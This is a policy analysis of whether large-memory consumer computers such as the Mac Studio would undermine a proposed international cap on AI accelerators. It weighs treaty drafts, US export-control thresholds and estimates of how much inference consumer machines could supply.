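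Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into more efficient AI training so that consumer computers never have to be monitored. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models. They doubt that anyone could monitor so many machines and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

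A separate article would affect ordinary computers by requiring member countries to get authorization before selling any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology to countries outside the treaty. These chips include the processor in every recent Mac. Members could still sell them to each other without restriction, unless the chips counted as AI chips.

The draft treaty would allow most inference, and companies could keep running existing models on monitored accelerators. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public, although the treaty would ban large amounts of further training on them. As of August 2025, they didn't think existing models were clearly capable enough to speed up the development of superintelligence much through inference alone. If a model could cause a catastrophe that way, they write, governments would have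 to control inference too, which would require more invasive measures. Their assessment of existing models is now more than a year old, and open-weight models have improved a lot since.

Under this treaty, most companies would have little reason to switch to Macs, because accelerators would still be available for inference. That could change if the treaty's governing council used its power to limit the annual production of AI chips. The limits would allow for replacements and modest growth, but if demand for inference grew faster than that, some buyers would probably turn to computers the limits didn't cover.

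### A Mac Studio measured in H100s

The choice of measure decides how much a Mac counts.

| | Nvidia H100 | M5 Ultra Mac Studio | One Mac in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 512 GB | 6.4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | about 1,200 GB/s | 0.36 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 990 trillion | 117 to 140 trillion (estimated) | 0.12 to 0.14 |

The same computer counts as more than six H100s by memory and as about an eighth of one by arithmetic speed.

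For training, arithmetic speed is the sensible measure. Scher and colleagues say that other properties, such as high-bandwidth memory, matter less than operations per second. One M5 Ultra running at half its peak speed would need about five years to reach even 10²² operations, the level at which the treaty would require approval, and its large memory would hardly shorten that time.

Arithmetic speed is also a rough guide to the total output of a machine that serves many users. In the earlier DeepSeek R1 comparison, an H200 did an estimated six to nine times as much work as an M5 Ultra handling one request at a time, and three to five times as much as one handling eight. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, which is seven to eight and a half times the M5 Ultra's. Counting Macs by arithmetic speed would therefore be about right if they handled one request at a time, but would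 understate their output by a factor of about two if they handled eight.

A limit based only on arithmetic speed does not account for which models a machine can run. The 4-bit version of GLM-5.3 takes 467 GB, which would require at least six H100s but fits on one Mac. Four linked Macs can hold a compressed Kimi K3, but together they count as only about half an H100, which is below the level at which the draft treaty would have governments monitor sales.

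The difference is larger still near the treaty's limit. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 TB of memory, enough for three copies of the 404 GB version of DeepSeek R1. M5 Ultras with the same total arithmetic speed would have at least 58 TB and could run more than a hundred copies, one per machine. Price is a partial safeguard. At $22,299 each, the Macs would cost at least $2.5 million, five times as much as the H100s.

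### The argument for exempting consumer chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss consumer chips more directly. They study a proposed security processor for manufacturers to build into AI hardware. The processor could prove to other countries what a chip had been doing, or block forbidden uses. They consider whether consumer GPUs would need the processor too, since the best gaming cards aren't dramatically slower than data-center chips and may offer better value.

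They conclude that governments could probably exempt consumer GPUs if someone makes reasonable efforts to limit the chips' usefulness for large-scale computing and to prevent any one buyer from stockpiling them. Some parts of their argument apply to large-memory Macs better than others.

One premise is that there are too few consumer GPUs for anyone to build a stockpile that rivals the big data centers. This is even more convincing for Macs with 256 or 512 GB of memory, which are much scarcer than gaming cards. But the premise concerns a single owner who wants to train a large model. Many owners can run inference independently, and their combined use could make a cap on inference somewhat less effective even if nobody had a stockpile.

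Aarne and Petrie also expect that intelligence agencies and data-center inspectors would notice if a government or large company used consumer chips on a large scale, and that a buyer who took a large share of all sales would be easy to detect. Large companies already avoid gaming cards in data centers, for legal and practical reasons. If regulators wanted more certainty, they could ask distributors to document a random sample of sales.

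A bulk order for 512 GB Macs would stand out because Apple makes few of them. However, demand for desktop Macs exceeded supply in 2026 without an obvious bulk buyer. If a similar rush happened under a cap, sales records might not show that any particular buyer was responsible.

Aarne and Petrie then consider what would happen if even small amounts of computing power turned out to be dangerous. Governments could require the security processor in new consumer chips, but they couldn't realistically recall the old ones. Malicious users would still have the older hardware, so the requirement would achieve little.

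People have bought powerful gaming cards for many years, but Apple has sold the 512 GB Mac Studio only since March 2025, with a long break in 2026. Most of the large-memory Macs that will exist in 2030 probably haven't been built yet, so controls on new sales would affect a much larger share of them than of gaming cards.

Millions of people buy graphics cards to play games. Aarne and Petrie argue that the benefits of restricting consumer GPUs wouldn't justify the administrative work, the harm to trade and the loss of access to computing. By contrast, a rule that applied only to the largest memory option would spare nearly all of Apple's customers, because few ordinary buyers want a computer that costs $22,299. The burden would fall on film studios, scientists and software developers.

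Aarne and Petrie concede that malicious users could still get small amounts of computing power from consumer GPUs, enough for inference and fine-tuning (training an existing model a little further). They think this is unlikely to be a serious security threat because the weights of powerful models would be kept inside protected data centers, leaving these users without a very dangerous model to run.

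That reasoning doesn't work for open-weight models, because the owner of a Mac can download them. The exemption may do little harm if the best open-weight models stay well behind the most dangerous closed models, but it loses its main safeguard if they catch up.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and examines how small a facility could be before the enforcement methods stop working. It covers only AI accelerators and leaves to further research whether consumer GPUs and CPUs could also be used to break an agreement.

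Of the eight proposals, only MIRI's includes export controls on chips not meant for AI, and only two include limits on chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the size limit falls, finding hidden facilities becomes impossible first, while governments could still monitor declared facilities and track new chips. Satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, which is more than 600 times MIRI's limit. Koopmanschap and Barten's favourable view of monitoring depends partly on leaving out older and general-purpose chips that lack built-in security. Including consumer computers would probably make enforcement look harder.

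### How US export rules measure chips

Unlike these proposals, US export controls are already law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which products need an export licence. Its category for AI chips is 3A090. In October 2023, BIS replaced the category's original criteria with two simpler paragraphs (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, Federal Register, 2023). Aarne and Petrie think the new version covered the right chips, because smuggling then replaced legal workarounds.

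The text as of February 2025 appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It uses two measures:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

If a chip supports several precisions, its TPP is the highest value that any of them gives. The figure includes all the processors on the chip but not the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, and an H100 has 15,840.

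| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A note to these paragraphs excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". Another note extends this exclusion to computers that contain such chips.

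The M5 Ultra's GPU has a TPP of about 1,900 to 2,200, based on the estimates of its 16-bit speed. The Neural Engine, a separate AI processor on Apple's chips, also counts towards the total. But it would have to contribute more than the whole GPU to bring the chip to 4,800, which is very unlikely. Apple sells the Mac Studio as a desktop computer, so the exclusion applies.

Apple likewise lists the Mac Studio under 5A992.c, a category for mass-market products with encryption, and states that none of its products fall under "regional stability" controls, the legal basis for the licences that AI chips need. The list predates the M5 Ultra, and Apple does not guarantee its accuracy, but the official text of the export rules supports the same conclusion for the M5 Ultra machine.

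Exporters therefore don't need an AI-chip licence for a Mac Studio, and they can ship it to most customers abroad without any individual licence. The general restrictions still apply. Apple's list of these includes the embargo on North Korea, the US government's lists of barred buyers, and limits on use in nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes.

Apple also reports that all its computers score below 15 on an older measure called adjusted peak performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced this measure for whole computers. The measure counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, but language models mostly use 16 bits or fewer, so it is nearly useless for comparing AI hardware.

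None of these measures includes memory capacity. The rules control high-bandwidth memory only by its speed per unit of area. Memory needs a licence for China if it delivers more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre. An LPDDR5 module that delivers 51 GB per second would exceed this limit only if it were smaller than about 26 square millimetres, and ordinary modules are much larger.

A more recent rule is based partly on the memory bandwidth of the whole chip. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) agreed to consider some exports to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB per second. The legal news site JD Supra describes total DRAM bandwidth as the combined bandwidth between the chip and its memory. According to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*,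 a new US tariff on certain chips combines the same two measures.

The rule is a precedent for including memory in a legal threshold, but it wouldn't restrict Macs. It limits memory bandwidth, and the M5 Ultra has less than a fifth of the permitted amount. It doesn't limit memory capacity, although the M5 Ultra has 3.6 times as much memory as an H200, one of the chips the rule was written to allow.

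The emphasis on arithmetic leads to odd results. Exporters need a licence or a special exception to ship Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card, which has 32 GB of memory, to China, but they need neither for a Mac with 16 times as much memory. The consumer exclusion doesn't cover the card because its TPP is about 6,700 at the 4-bit speed Nvidia advertises, even after halving the figure to remove the gain from skipping zeros.

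The Mac Studio could come under the same rules as the gaming card even if the law and the computer's memory stayed the same. A successor to the M5 Ultra with 2.1 to 2.6 times its arithmetic speed would reach the 4,800 threshold, and Apple claims a larger gain than that from the M3 Ultra to the M5 Ultra.

### Where "consumer" ends

The same chip can be in a computer on someone's desk or in a data center. Since 2024, Apple has run part of its AI service, Private Cloud Compute, on servers with Apple chips. Companies such as Amazon and MacStadium also rent out Macs in data centers, mainly to developers who build and test apps for Apple's devices. These are ordinary retail Macs, and those with enough memory can run language models as well as Macs in people's homes.

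A cap on accelerator sales wouldn't cover Apple's servers, because Apple doesn't sell them. A cap on the accelerators that companies make or hold could cover them, but only if it defined accelerators to include chips originally designed for personal computers. Otherwise, Apple could build as many AI servers as its chip supply allowed while the cap limited its competitors.

The US exclusion depends on how a company designs and markets a chip, so a retail Mac remains a consumer product even when a rental company puts it in a data center. The exclusion would be less clear if Apple used the M5 Ultra in its own servers, because a regulator could argue that the chip was designed for data centers. Without the exclusion, paragraph .b would cover the chip if its TPP reached 2,400 and its total area was no more than 1,500 square millimetres. At the higher estimate, the GPU alone is only 7 percent short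 of that TPP. Apple's classification assumes that the exclusion applies.

The exclusion has a useful upper limit, a TPP of 4,800. If the 20 petaflops that Nvidia advertises for its DGX Station includes the speedup from zero-skipping, as the DGX Spark's figure does, the Station's chip has a TPP of about 40,000. That is far above the limit, so calling the machine a desktop does not qualify its chip for the exclusion.

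MIRI's draft instead bases its rule on where the machines are and how many there are. Rented Macs would count once those in one building together exceeded 16 H100-equivalents, however Apple had marketed them, while someone with a single Mac would never be affected. This suits a cap better than a test based on marketing because it distinguishes a commercial inference service from a person with a computer.

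The threshold would need a unit other than arithmetic speed, however, because under that measure a rental company could have more than a hundred M5 Ultras, or about 600 M3 Ultras, before anyone had to monitor them. The location test would also cover a film studio that edits on 150 Macs. An inspector could soon see what the Macs were for, but the studio would still have to declare them and accept inspections.

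### Four options for a cap

A government that wanted to limit inference could exempt consumer machines, set a memory threshold, require sellers to report large orders, or limit how many machines people can link. The table shows how each option would treat three cases, assuming a threshold of more than 256 GB per machine.

| | One 512 GB Mac at home | Four linked 512 GB Macs | 150 separate 512 GB Macs in a data center |
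|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| Memory threshold | covered | covered | covered |
| Reporting of large orders | not covered | depends on the limit | reported at purchase |
| Limit on linked machines | not covered | depends on the limit | not covered |

Exempting consumer machines would be the cheapest and least intrusive option. Nobody would have to register a personal computer, and regulators could concentrate on the data centers where most AI hardware is. An exemption would also be easier to negotiate than a rule that affects ordinary buyers in every country. The main objection is that a cap would push buyers towards whatever it exempted, and how much that matters depends on how much inference the exempt machines could supply in total. An exemption based only on the word "consumer" would also give manufacturers a reason to sell increasingly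 fast chips under that label. A performance ceiling like the American one would reduce this problem.

**A memory threshold** would address the main weakness of rules based on arithmetic. A limit above 256 GB would cover the largest Mac Studio but leave out nearly every laptop, gaming PC and DGX Spark.

Choosing a memory threshold that stays useful is difficult because quantization and better small models keep reducing the memory needed for a given level of ability. GLM-5.3-Flash takes 178 GB at 4 bits, and a threshold low enough to cover it would affect many more buyers. Capacity alone would also be a poor test, because ordinary database servers often have more memory than any Mac. The rule would have to count only memory that a GPU or similar processor can read quickly, perhaps by combining capacity with the bandwidth measure that BIS already uses. Even then, it would apply equally to a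 scientist who simulates proteins and someone who runs a chatbot.

**Reporting of large orders.** Aarne and Petrie assume that bulk buying would be visible, and a rule requiring sellers to report large orders would make that more certain. Apple and a limited number of retailers sell nearly all new Macs, so few companies would have to file reports. The rule wouldn't affect people who buy one or two machines. It would need to measure orders by memory or number of machines rather than arithmetic speed.

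*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a 2023 US executive order that required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting is practical, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies had a reason to mislead. A cluster of Macs would need more than 700,000 M5 Ultras to reach the order's computing threshold.

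The same order required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. A similar rule for companies that rent out Macs would cover machines that don't appear in a customer's purchase records. Ansari notes that such checks are simple for one provider but hard to coordinate among several.

Reports only provide information, however. Many large orders would come from employers buying computers for their staff, and officials would have to work out which orders deserved attention. Reporting would also do little about a rise in demand from thousands of small buyers. It would give governments records of who owns powerful computers, which some people would reasonably object to.

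A limit on linked machines could follow MIRI's 25-gigabit test. A single Thunderbolt 5 cable carries up to 80 gigabits per second, so linked Macs already meet the networking part of MIRI's definition and are exempt only because their arithmetic is slow. Aarne and Petrie suggest a gentler measure, a small tax on fast networking in consumer chips. Apple could also use macOS to limit cluster size, since linked Macs depend on its software for their fastest connections.

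Such limits make sense for training. Scher and colleagues point out that training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so their treaty would let inspectors restrict network speeds in data centers. The limits would do little to reduce total inference, because separate Macs produce more total output than linked ones when the model fits on one machine. A strict limit could also interfere with storage drives and displays that use the same ports.

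For a cap meant to limit inference, the most reasonable approach is probably to exempt consumer machines below a performance ceiling, count large-memory machines in data centers by their memory, and require sellers to report large orders. This would cover companies that tried to replace accelerators with Macs and leave individual owners alone.

A memory limit for individual buyers would be much harder to justify. It would make sense only if it were dangerous for even one person to run a strong open-weight model. In that case, stopping developers from publishing the weights would be more direct, because people can also run published weights on hardware that a memory limit wouldn't cover.

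## How much inference capacity the consumer machines could add under a cap

Consumer machines would probably supply a tenth of the world's inference only if a cap cut data-center accelerators to about 1 percent of the number that existed at the start of 2026. That figure depends on several guesses, and reasonable alternatives give anything from 0.2 to 11 percent. The estimate multiplies four inputs:

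total output = machines with enough memory × share whose owners use them for AI × fraction of the day in use × output per machine under load

Decent measurements exist only for the last input. Apple doesn't publish its sales by model or the mix of memory sizes, and nobody knows how many hours a day people run local models.

### How many machines there are

Estimates of total Mac shipments are fairly good, and they add up to about 27 million Macs from July 2025 to June 2026. The market-research firm IDC counted 6.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 (IDC, 2025), 7.1 million in the fourth (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026), and 6.2 million in the first quarter of 2026 (MacRumors, 2026). For the second quarter, 9to5Mac (2026) reports that Apple had 9.9 percent of 68.2 million PCs, or about 6.8 million. Gartner (2025), a rival of IDC, counted 9 percent fewer Macs for the third quarter of 2025, but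 that difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

The Mac Studio's share is much less certain. Consumer Intelligence Research Partners (CIRP) put it at 0.5 percent of Mac sales, according to MacDailyNews' *MacBooks account for 86% of total Mac sales; Mac desktops just 14%* (2025). MacTech's *The Mac mini and Mac Studio are a small slice of a small segment* (2026) reports a newer CIRP estimate of about 2 percent for the two computers together, most of it from the Mac mini. AppleInsider noted that an earlier CIRP report covered only US sales and that the firm doesn't explain its method. CIRP's 2025 figures also gave the Mac Pro 3 percent, six times the Mac Studio's share. This is hard to believe because the Mac Pro was older and more expensive, so the survey is probably unreliable for small categories.

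Apple sold about 45 million Macs between March 2025, when the 512 GB Mac Studio came out, and November 2026. If 0.5 percent of them were Mac Studios, that is 225,000 machines. If one in ten of those had at least 256 GB of memory, there are about 22,000 such machines. The one-in-ten figure is a guess that allows for the months when Apple sold no such version. If Mac Studios were 0.3 percent of sales and one in twenty had that much memory, the total would be 7,000. At 1 percent and one in five, it would be 90,000.

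Computers with 96 to 192 GB are far more common, and many of them are laptops. Apple has sold MacBook Pros with 128 GB since late 2023. CIRP's figures imply that MacBook Pros make up about half of all Macs sold, so Apple has probably sold around 40 million MacBook Pros in that time. If 0.5 to 1 percent of them have 128 GB, that is 200,000 to 400,000 laptops. Mac Studios in this memory range, DGX Sparks and AMD machines add to this, but Nvidia and AMD don't report sales of those products separately. The total might be 500,000, but that is a guess and could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

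### How much people use them, and what they produce

Local-model software is popular among developers. Zhang and colleagues found that Ollama, llama.cpp and LM Studio are installed on Macs hundreds of thousands of times a year, and that mlx-lm, which runs only on Apple's chips, is downloaded 1.45 million times a month. Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google's Gemma models, many of which fit on a laptop, have passed 900 million downloads. These counts are a poor measure of the number of users, because automated software tests download the same files repeatedly. Even half a million installations a year would be one for every 54 Macs sold.

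People who paid for 128 GB or more are much more likely to run models, but many bought the memory for video or scientific work. The central estimate assumes that 30 percent of owners use their machines for AI and keep the GPU busy for two hours a day, the equivalent of 120 one-minute requests.

The estimate measures output by the number of consumer machines needed to match one H100 or H200 running the same model at full load. In the earlier comparison, matching one of these GPUs on DeepSeek R1 took 12 to 17 M3 Ultras serving one request at a time, or as few as eight if each served several. On gpt-oss-120b, it took 19 M5 Max machines to match an H100. Most of the computers with 96 to 192 GB have older or slower chips. Apple claims that the M5 Max processes prompts up to 3.9 times as fast as the M4 Max, so it might take about 45 of the older machines to match an H100.

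| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macs with 256 GB or more | 7,000 | 22,000 | 90,000 | shipments and survey; memory mix guessed |
| Computers with 96 to 192 GB | 150,000 | 500,000 | 1.5 million | guess |
| Share used for AI | 10% | 30% | 60% | guess |
| Busy time per day | 1 hour | 2 hours | 8 hours | guess |
| Macs with 256 GB or more per accelerator | 17 | 12 | 8 | measurements of R1, partly estimated |
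| Computers with 96 to 192 GB per accelerator | 45 | 30 | 20 | one measurement of gpt-oss-120b, otherwise estimated |

An H100 does 38 times as many operations per second as an M3 Ultra. Converting by that ratio alone would understate the Mac's output by a factor of two to five.

### The world's accelerators

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's AI chips add up to more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI published the estimate in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Cuofano's *The State of AI Compute* (2026) gives 21.3 million for the end of 2025. The calculations below use 20 million.

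The stock is certainly larger than 20 million by now. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025 and that companies installed 2.7 times as much new capacity as in 2024. If the stock was 20 million at the end of 2025, about 13 million was added that year. Adding the same amount in 2026 would bring the stock to 33 million by the end of the year. If new capacity instead grew 2.7-fold again, the stock would reach about 56 million. Using 20 million therefore overstates the consumer machines' importance.

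Epoch AI also warns that its H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit arithmetic speed and suit training better than work limited by memory bandwidth. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and a B200 or B300 as about 2.3. Per H100-equivalent, in the earlier benchmark results, a B300 did about a quarter less work on R1 than an H200, while a B200 did about twice as much on gpt-oss-120b as an H100. The errors are in both directions, so treating each H100-equivalent as one accelerator is good enough here.

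### Owners using the machines they have

If all these consumer machines ran day and night, their output would match about 18,500 accelerators. About 90 percent of it would come from computers with 96 to 192 GB of memory, which can't run the largest models. If 30 percent of owners used their machines for two hours a day, the total would be about 460 accelerators, or 0.002 percent of the world's stock. Estimates range from 16 to 17,000 accelerators, and even the highest is less than 0.1 percent of the stock.

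The share looks larger when measured in tokens. At central values, the consumer machines would process about 3.8 million tokens per second, counting prompts and answers. Google's model APIs, which developers use to access its models, process 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 533 million per second, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*. The consumer machines would process 0.7 percent as many.

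*Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (TechRadar, 2026) reports SanDisk's estimate of 150 quadrillion tokens worldwide in 2026, or about 5 billion per second. SanDisk sells storage for AI data centers and hasn't published its assumptions, but its figure isn't far from others. *Today, the token economy is emerging* (Hale, 2026) reports 140 trillion tokens a day for China, or 1.6 billion per second. By SanDisk's figure, the consumer machines would account for about 0.08 percent of the world's tokens, more than 30 times their share of the hardware.

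The two shares differ because the world's accelerators process far fewer tokens than they could with a small model. Five billion tokens per second spread over 20 million accelerators is 250 tokens per second each, while a busy H100 can process about 9,000 with gpt-oss-120b. Companies also use accelerators to train models and run much larger ones, and they keep some capacity in reserve for busy hours.

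Token counts are a poor measure of capacity for other reasons too. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that they mostly reflect computing effort rather than useful work, and they don't measure effort consistently. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, more than 85 percent of the tokens used by agents are prompts the server had already processed and stored, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (2026). The hardware comparison is more reliable because it uses the same model on both sides. It also suits a cap better, since companies with few accelerators would try to get as much out of each one as possible.

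### Firms replacing paid cloud services

Some buyers already build server farms from Macs, according to MacTech. Whether many firms would do the same depends on the price of cloud tokens. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index in which the average price was 99 cents per million tokens in September 2026, down from more than $2 in June.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees who each use a million tokens a day, 250 working days a year. At 99 cents per million tokens, the cloud bill is about $250,000 a year. An M5 Ultra serving eight requests at once might process 310 tokens per second, or about 9 million in an eight-hour day, so the firm would need 112 of them. At $22,299 each for the 512 GB version, they would cost $2.5 million, or $620,000 a year over four years.

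Cloud prices would therefore have to rise about two and a half times before the Macs paid for themselves. That break-even price is only slightly above the June 2026 level, and a strict cap could easily push prices higher. Firms content with a smaller model could buy the 256 GB version for $10,799 and would nearly break even at September's price.

Heavy use of agents would need far more hardware. OpenAI's researchers each use about $600 worth of tokens a day, or about 600 million tokens at the index price. If 85 percent of those are stored prompts, 90 million still need processing, which four to seven M5 Ultras could handle running day and night. The number of tokens may be lower, because the models these researchers use probably cost more than average. Some of the researchers use $7,000 worth a day, about 12 times as much.

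How many Macs firms could get depends on Apple's supply, and the 2026 shortage showed that this supply grows slowly. If CIRP's 0.5 percent is right, Apple sells about 135,000 Mac Studios of all kinds a year. The central guess is that firms buy 100,000 M5 Ultras with 512 GB and keep them busy 40 percent of the time. If it takes five of these to match one accelerator, the Macs would add the output of 8,000 accelerators for $2.2 billion.

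The low estimate assumes 30,000 machines, each busy a quarter of the time, which would match about 830 accelerators. The high estimate assumes 400,000 machines, each busy 80 percent of the time and serving several requests at once, which would match 107,000 accelerators. To supply them, Apple would have to make 400,000 of its most expensive desktops, equal to three years of current sales of all Mac Studio models.

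### One buyer with 10,000 machines

A wealthy organization might try to avoid the cap by buying 10,000 Macs with 512 GB each. The Macs would cost $223 million, not counting racks, network equipment or staff. If each drew 250 watts, they would use 2.5 megawatts, and the electricity would cost about $3.3 million a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The 250-watt figure is a guess; the M3 Ultra drew 160 to 180 watts running R1.

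Running R1 day and night, the Macs would process 1.6 to 3.1 million tokens per second, about as many as 1,100 to 3,200 H200s. At the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000, that many accelerators would cost $35 million to $100 million. The Macs would cost two to six times as much but use a similar amount of electricity. They could answer 10,000 people at once at about 22 tokens per second each, or 80,000 people at about 7 tokens per second each.

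This would be a serious private AI service, but tiny by world standards. It would add at most 0.02 percent to the stock of accelerators and process 0.3 to 0.6 percent as many tokens as Google's APIs. The world's AI chips draw more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder, about 4,000 times as much as these Macs would.

Buying 10,000 machines would also be hard to hide, because by the central estimate that is almost half of all the Macs with at least 256 GB that Apple has sold so far. The building might be easier to hide, since satellites can reliably find only data centers above about 10 megawatts.

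### How low the cap would have to be

Let *M* be the output of the consumer machines, measured in fully loaded accelerators, and *N* the number of accelerators the cap allows. Some of these would train models or stand idle. If half of their full capacity goes to inference (another guess), consumer machines supply a tenth of all inference when

M ÷ (M + 0.5 × N) = 0.1, which gives N = 18 × M.

| Output in accelerators | Low | Central | High |
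|---|---|---|---|
| Owners using existing machines | 16 | 460 | 17,000 |
| Firms buying new Macs | 830 | 8,000 | 107,000 |
| One buyer with 10,000 Macs | 1,100 | 2,000 | 3,200 |
| Total | 2,000 | 10,500 | 127,000 |
| Cap at which they supply a tenth | 36,000 | 190,000 | 2.3 million |
| Cap as a share of 20 million | 0.2% | 0.9% | 11% |

At central values, the cap would have to allow only about 190,000 accelerators worldwide. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the stock at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about 14 million accelerators, nearly all of which would have to be switched off. A cap that froze or halved the stock would leave consumer machines with about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of all inference.

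Counting tokens instead gives a somewhat higher threshold. The three central scenarios together would process about 15 million tokens per second. That would be a tenth of the total if accelerators processed about 140 million per second, which is 3 percent of SanDisk's estimate for 2026. By either measure, a government that wanted to limit inference to a few percent of today's level would have to account for consumer machines.

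The high estimate depends mostly on firms buying 400,000 large Macs, and it uses a favourable guess for every input. It seems unlikely within two years of a cap but is more plausible over five years, because firms would have a lasting reason to buy and Apple would have time to reserve memory and chips.

### What a small amount of capacity is enough for

A small share of world inference can still be enough for some purposes. An M5 Ultra running R1 could generate about 22 tokens per second for one request, or a total of about 56 across eight simultaneous requests. The table uses the higher figure for every use except the private user's, and excludes the time spent reading prompts.

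| Use | Tokens written | M5 Ultras needed |
|---|---|---|
| One person, 200 answers a day of 1,000 tokens each | 200,000 a day | 1, for 2.5 hours a day |
| A fine-tuning set | 500 million | 10, for 10 days |
| Ten million short messages | 3 billion | 20, for a month |
| 100,000 agents, each with one request open | about 700,000 per second, or 7 per agent | 12,500 |
| A chat service with 100 million daily users, 5,000 tokens each | 500 billion a day | about 100,000 |
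| Training data for a large model | 1 trillion | 10,000, for three weeks |

A private user therefore loses almost nothing under a cap, as long as a good enough open-weight model exists. The same is true of a small malicious group. If the danger comes from what the model knows or can work out, an accelerator cap does not reduce it, because the group needs only one copy of the model and slow answers only delay it. A group with 20 machines and about $450,000, or less if it uses a smaller model, could also produce bulk text, such as millions of fraudulent messages.

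Large numbers of agents are much harder to run on Macs. The table assumes that each agent sends one request at a time, but Zhang and colleagues note that a single coding agent can send 4 to 16 at once. At four requests per agent, 100,000 agents would need 50,000 Macs. The agents would also spend much of their time reading code and documents, so the actual number of Macs would be higher. A company hoping to speed up its research with a very large number of AI agents would need data-center hardware, so a cap could limit that company effectively.

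Mass services are out of reach for similar reasons. The service in the table has 100 million daily users, and Pichai says the Gemini app has 950 million monthly users. Demand also peaks at certain hours, so the operator would need well over 100,000 Macs.

One Mac running R1 would need more than 500 years to generate a trillion tokens of training data, but a few machines can generate enough to fine-tune an existing model. A cap would therefore hinder training new large models on synthetic text much more than fine-tuning existing ones.

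### Pooling machines over the internet

Software could pool idle computers to serve strangers' requests, much as volunteers once lent their PCs to scientific projects. If every existing machine with at least 96 GB ran around the clock, consumer machines' total capacity would rise from the equivalent of 460 accelerators to 18,500. Combined with the other two scenarios, this would let consumer machines supply a tenth of inference capacity at a higher cap, about 500,000 accelerators, or 2.6 percent of the stock. Almost no pool could recruit every owner, so the real effect would be much smaller.

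Several computers can also be pooled to run a model too large for any one of them. Zhang and colleagues mention Petals, which lets people serve a model together on their GPUs, and Prima.cpp, which links different kinds of home computers, including Macs. The model has to be divided by layers because home connections are far too slow for other ways of splitting it.

Four 128 GB machines in different homes could together hold the 404 GB version of R1. If a message takes 40 milliseconds to get from one home to the next, the four trips needed for each token, including the one back to the first machine, take 160 milliseconds. Reading the active parameters takes another 80 milliseconds at a DGX Spark's bandwidth, so the group generates about four tokens per second at best. If the software instead split every layer across the machines, the 122 exchanges needed for each token would take almost five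 seconds.

Long prompts would also be slow. A 10,000-token prompt produces about 143 MB of intermediate results at each handover, which would take about a minute to upload at 20 megabits per second. The machines can work on other people's requests while they wait, so distance reduces the speed for each user more than the total output. Reliability is a bigger problem for total output, because if each home computer is available 90 percent of the time, all four are available at once only 66 percent of the time.

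Quality would vary too. In a classification test by Zhang and colleagues with five examples in the prompt, the same model scored 0.74 on a reference system and 0.45 on the popular program ollama, probably because of how ollama formatted the examples. If a pool used many different programs, a customer could get noticeably worse answers from some machines and would have trouble finding out why.

### What would change the estimate

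Better small models would change the estimate most, because many more computers would have enough memory to run them. They wouldn't make each Mac much more competitive with an accelerator, since small models also run faster on accelerators. Suppose a model that fits on every new Mac became good enough for most work. A basic M5 laptop has an eighth of the M5 Ultra's GPU cores and bandwidth, so it might take about 60 to match an accelerator. A single year's Mac sales, 27 million machines, would then match 450,000 accelerators at full use, or about 11,000 if 30 percent of owners used them for two hours a day. This is 24 times the central estimate for existing large-memory machines.

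Other manufacturers sell about ten times as many PCs as Apple. Most of these PCs have weaker graphics processors, but a few years' sales of them could still increase the consumer total several times over. A memory threshold aimed at the Mac Studio would not cover any of them.

Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that mid-tier models offer 90 percent of the ability of the best models at a sixth of the cost. But a cheaper model isn't always smaller, and many mid-tier models aren't open-weight, so not all of them can run on consumer machines.

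Longer reasoning reduces the number of people each machine can serve. If a model writes 50,000 tokens before it answers, an M5 Ultra running R1 takes about 38 minutes per question. Data centers also gain a larger advantage, because processing requests in large batches helps most while the model is writing. If the strongest models depend increasingly on long reasoning, consumer machines will be less able to replace paid services, although someone with a single hard question can still leave a Mac running overnight.

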